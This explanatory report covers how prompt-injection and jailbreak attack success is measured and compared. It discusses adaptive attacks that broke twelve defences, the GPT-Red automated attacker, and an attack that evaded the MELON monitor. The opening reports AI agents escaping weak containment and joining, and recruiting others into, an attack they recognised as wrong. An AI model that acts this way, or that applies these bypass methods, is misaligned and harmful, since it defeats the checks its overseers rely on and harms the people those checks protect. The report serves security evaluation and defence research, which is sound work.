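Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why so many joined an attack that they recognised as wrong. One of Anthropic's models stopped in a similar position, so an open connection doesn't make an attack inevitable. Anthropic sees tentative signs that more advanced models respond more appropriately. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three separate incidents, and Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took most of the actions at AISI.

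Even if judgement improves, the risk can grow with capability, because a more skilled agent finds more gaps. The number of agents also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for its test. If one agent in 10,000 would start an unsanctioned project, a test with 20,000 agents would include two on average, and those two could recruit others. In OpenAI's test, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours.

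The October guidance tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, which amounts to treating their own agents as possible intruders. This is easier in a test, which the operator can cut off from the outside world, than in a company where the agent needs email and a bank account to do its job.

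## How attack success is measured and what can be compared

An attack success rate is a fraction whose numerator and denominator depend on the system being attacked. For an image classifier, researchers count the test images for which some allowed change produces a wrong label. For a jailbreak, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful. For an agent, a program checks the test environment afterwards to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

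| Target | What counts as a success | Usual denominator | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A wrong label within a distance bound | Test images | A weak attack makes the model look robust, and attacks outside the bound don't count |
| Chatbot | A reply that the judge scores as harmful | Harmful requests, or prompts sent | The judge makes mistakes, and an attack can learn to exploit them |
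| Agent | An unauthorised action completed in the test environment | Pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, or attempts | The check may count harmless actions, and a clumsy agent may fail at the attacker's task |

Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts work, and the judge catches all of them but also marks 2% of the harmless replies as harmful. The measured total will be about 30 successes. Automated attackers make this worse because they search for whatever scores well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that raised its score just by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

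An agent can appear secure because it is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. *CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks, too few to separate good defences from bad ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one automated attack hijacked this model on 17.5% of a set of hard tasks and the much more capable Qwen3.6-27B on 70%. The larger model may be more likely to follow injected instructions, or just better at completing them.

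Testers can't simply count an agent's refusals, as they often do with chatbots. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models as agents and found that they rarely refused an injected instruction explicitly. An agent that didn't carry out the instruction may have recognised the attack, overlooked it or never reached it.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Papers that propose a defence for language models often test it with static attacks, a fixed list of texts that worked on an earlier model. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 such defences to test how they cope with an attacker who adapts. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

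They used four attack methods and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence. In all four, the attacker proposes texts, scores the results and uses the best texts to write new ones.

- The gradient method searches for token swaps, as in the suffix attack on chatbots. The researchers used it on only one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model gets five tries at a target, seeing the output and a score after each. The researchers run 32 such sessions per target and update the attacking model's parameters between them.
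- The search method keeps a pool of promising texts, which a language model rewrites. It may query the target up to 800 times.
- The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Success rate of the adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
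| Separate detectors, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, failed against attacks that presented the attacker's task as a step the request required, because repeating the request does not contradict that claim. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked. When the attacker knew the design, the search found texts that had no malicious effect if the task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

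The most quoted contrast is that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The static results vary by model, however. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections, where static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time with no added defence. Spotlighting barely helped on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reducing static attack success from 30% to 28% and adaptive attack success from 100% to 99%.

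The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly how static tests can mislead. With no added defence, the model withstood every static attack, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who added a useless defence to this model and ran only the static test could have reported a perfect result. GPT-5 Mini is also the exception to the headline figure, because the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't test this.

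The study doesn't rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. It also left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan before they read outside text, because the attack couldn't have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results therefore concern defences that depend on a model or detector judging correctly. The case for adaptive testing of these defences is strong, and NIST reached the same conclusion from its own agent-hijacking experiments.

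### People against algorithms

Nasr and colleagues attribute the weak testing partly to the history of the field. Algorithms that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent, break image defences far more reliably than any person could by hand, so a researcher's main job is to write and run the right code. When the field turned to language models, researchers expected similar algorithms to work as well. But the original suffix attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries) to optimise 20 tokens, and experts working by trial and error still routinely did better.

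Their own comparison covers 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of one program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. These results are good evidence that a crowd outperforms one run, but only weak evidence that a skilled individual outperforms the algorithm.

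By July 2026 the advantage had probably shifted from human to automated attackers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time. They tested it on scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt per scenario, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office.

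OpenAI ran this test itself, and GPT-Red could try attacks on the target before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Anyone can still run twenty gradient steps on a small image classifier, whereas GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Few academics who propose a defence could test it that thoroughly.

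In the same paper, results for one model vary widely with the test. In a static test that replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. When GPT-Red attacked the model afresh, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker of equal skill might do better. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on groups of difficult attacks and tasks that they had kept out of its training, and it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the group.

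### One attempt and a hundred

As with a false sign that has to fool a car only once, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

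The formula overstates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. A 1% average could mean that the attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, so a hundred attempts at each task would still break only 1% of them. The results for GPT-5 Mini without a defence show some of this variation. Successful searches needed a median of 58 queries. If every query in every scenario had the same chance of success, that median would imply about 1.2% per query, and 800 queries would break practically every scenario, but a quarter of them were not broken.

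The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from failures. Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones, in which the attacker saw each result before trying again. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

Success rates per attempt also depend on who is attacking. In Nasr's competition, 0.4% to 0.9% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 47% of its scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may have made the agent more vulnerable, but more skilled participants, or people resubmitting a text that worked, could also explain the difference.

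A measured attack success rate of zero still has a margin of error. *CounterSteer* gives a 95% confidence interval with every count, including zeros. By the same method, zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, and zero in 720 attempts with a rate of up to about 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts.

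### Thousands of copies of one attack

The number of successful attacks a tool finds is another doubtful measure. In the experiment that Zorz reported, the larger of two attack collections produced the weaker defence, leaving 19 of 40 tasks open to attack, compared with 11 for the smaller collection. The gap was much smaller in the other three set-ups in the original paper by He and colleagues, where the counts for the larger and smaller collections were 11 and 10, 8 and 6, and 5 and 6. Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good.

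Their explanation, that both tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, kept rewording a few tricks, has better support. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies, and measured how well this dictionary explained attacks that neither tool had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell, although both collections kept growing. PISmith had the larger collection and had broken 68.75% of its 560 practice tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer.

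PIPETTE's attack tool, which is rewarded for new strategies, reached about 0.6 and produced the best defence in all four set-ups. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm in itself. The training method also mattered. With PISmith's collection, Qwen3-4B was vulnerable on 19 tasks after reinforcement learning but on 5 after learning to imitate recordings of correct behaviour.

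A vendor's count of successful attacks would therefore be more informative if the vendor also reported the number of distinct techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) describes another automated attacker and reports the diversity of that attacker's techniques as a separate result.

### What a defence costs

A defence can prevent every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything, so an evaluation also has to measure how much useful work the agent still completes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measure benign utility, the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacks, and utility under attack, the share completed when hostile text is present. InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks they examined, can't measure either because it fixes the tool calls in advance, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score on it.

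Measuring only benign utility can hide how much a defence disrupts an agent's work under attack. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B completed 63.9% of ordinary tasks with the detector PromptGuard and 61.9% without a defence. PromptGuard also reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 46.2% to 0.2%. But under that attack the agent completed only 16.2% of the user's tasks, about half as many as with no defence. The detector discards the whole document, so an attacker who can't take over the agent can still stop it from working.

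High utility under attack doesn't prove that an agent is safe, since it can pay the right invoice and also forward the user's mail to a stranger. The user cares about the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the task and ignores the attacker. If U is the utility under attack and A is the attack success rate, this share lies between U − A and the smaller of U and 1 − A. On Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier defence called SecOPD had U = 92.5% and A = 30%, so between 62.5% and 70% of its runs met both conditions. PIPETTE had a slightly lower U of 90%, but its A was 5%, so its share was between 85% and 90%.

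The utility lost to a defence also varies with the model. CaMeL kept about 65% of GPT-4o's benign utility in figures cited by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but 93% of Qwen3-4B's in He and colleagues' tests, and it did not reduce Llama-3.1-8B's. Small models may already fail most of the tasks that CaMeL makes impossible. A defence tested only on a weak model can therefore look safer and less damaging to utility than it would on a strong one.

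### Which numbers can be compared

The soundest comparison tests one system with and without a defence, against the same attacker with the same number of attempts. Comparing models is harder. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables. These two aims conflict because an adaptive attacker writes a different text for each model, so a tester can hold only the attacker and its budget constant.

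The same attacker may be more effective against some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against reading too much into its comparisons between models because Gray Swan, which ran the test, had trained its automated attacker against Claude models. A model unlike Claude may therefore look more robust than it is.

Raw percentages from different kinds of system can't be compared. An attacker defeats the best listed CIFAR-10 classifier on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, while about 3% of attempts succeeded in the 2026 agent competition. The first figure counts each image once, however many steps the attack took, while the second counts every attempt, including failed drafts. Participants in the competition beat all 13 models at least once. The classifier's figure also depends on limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255, and text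 has no equivalent limit.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean different things for different defences. For a text filter, it means only that none of the tested attacks succeeded. For CaMeL, it partly reflects a rule that also holds for untried attacks, much as a certified radius covers every change to an input up to a stated size.

The direction of an effect is more likely to hold across tests than its size. Classifiers trained against a one-step attack failed against an iterated one, stickers that had never made a simulated car run a STOP sign often did so after they were redesigned, and prompt defences that passed static tests failed adaptive ones. In each case, the first test used too weak an attack. Differences between 70% and 95% in these results reflect the test conditions more than which kind of system is safer.

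The time and money an attacker spends are the best candidates for a common scale, because an hour of expert work or a dollar of computing means the same whether the target is a camera or an agent. The UK AI Security Institute reports the hours its experts need for a jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues give a price in dollars. Most studies of image classifiers and agents report neither, so for now this comparison covers only a few systems.
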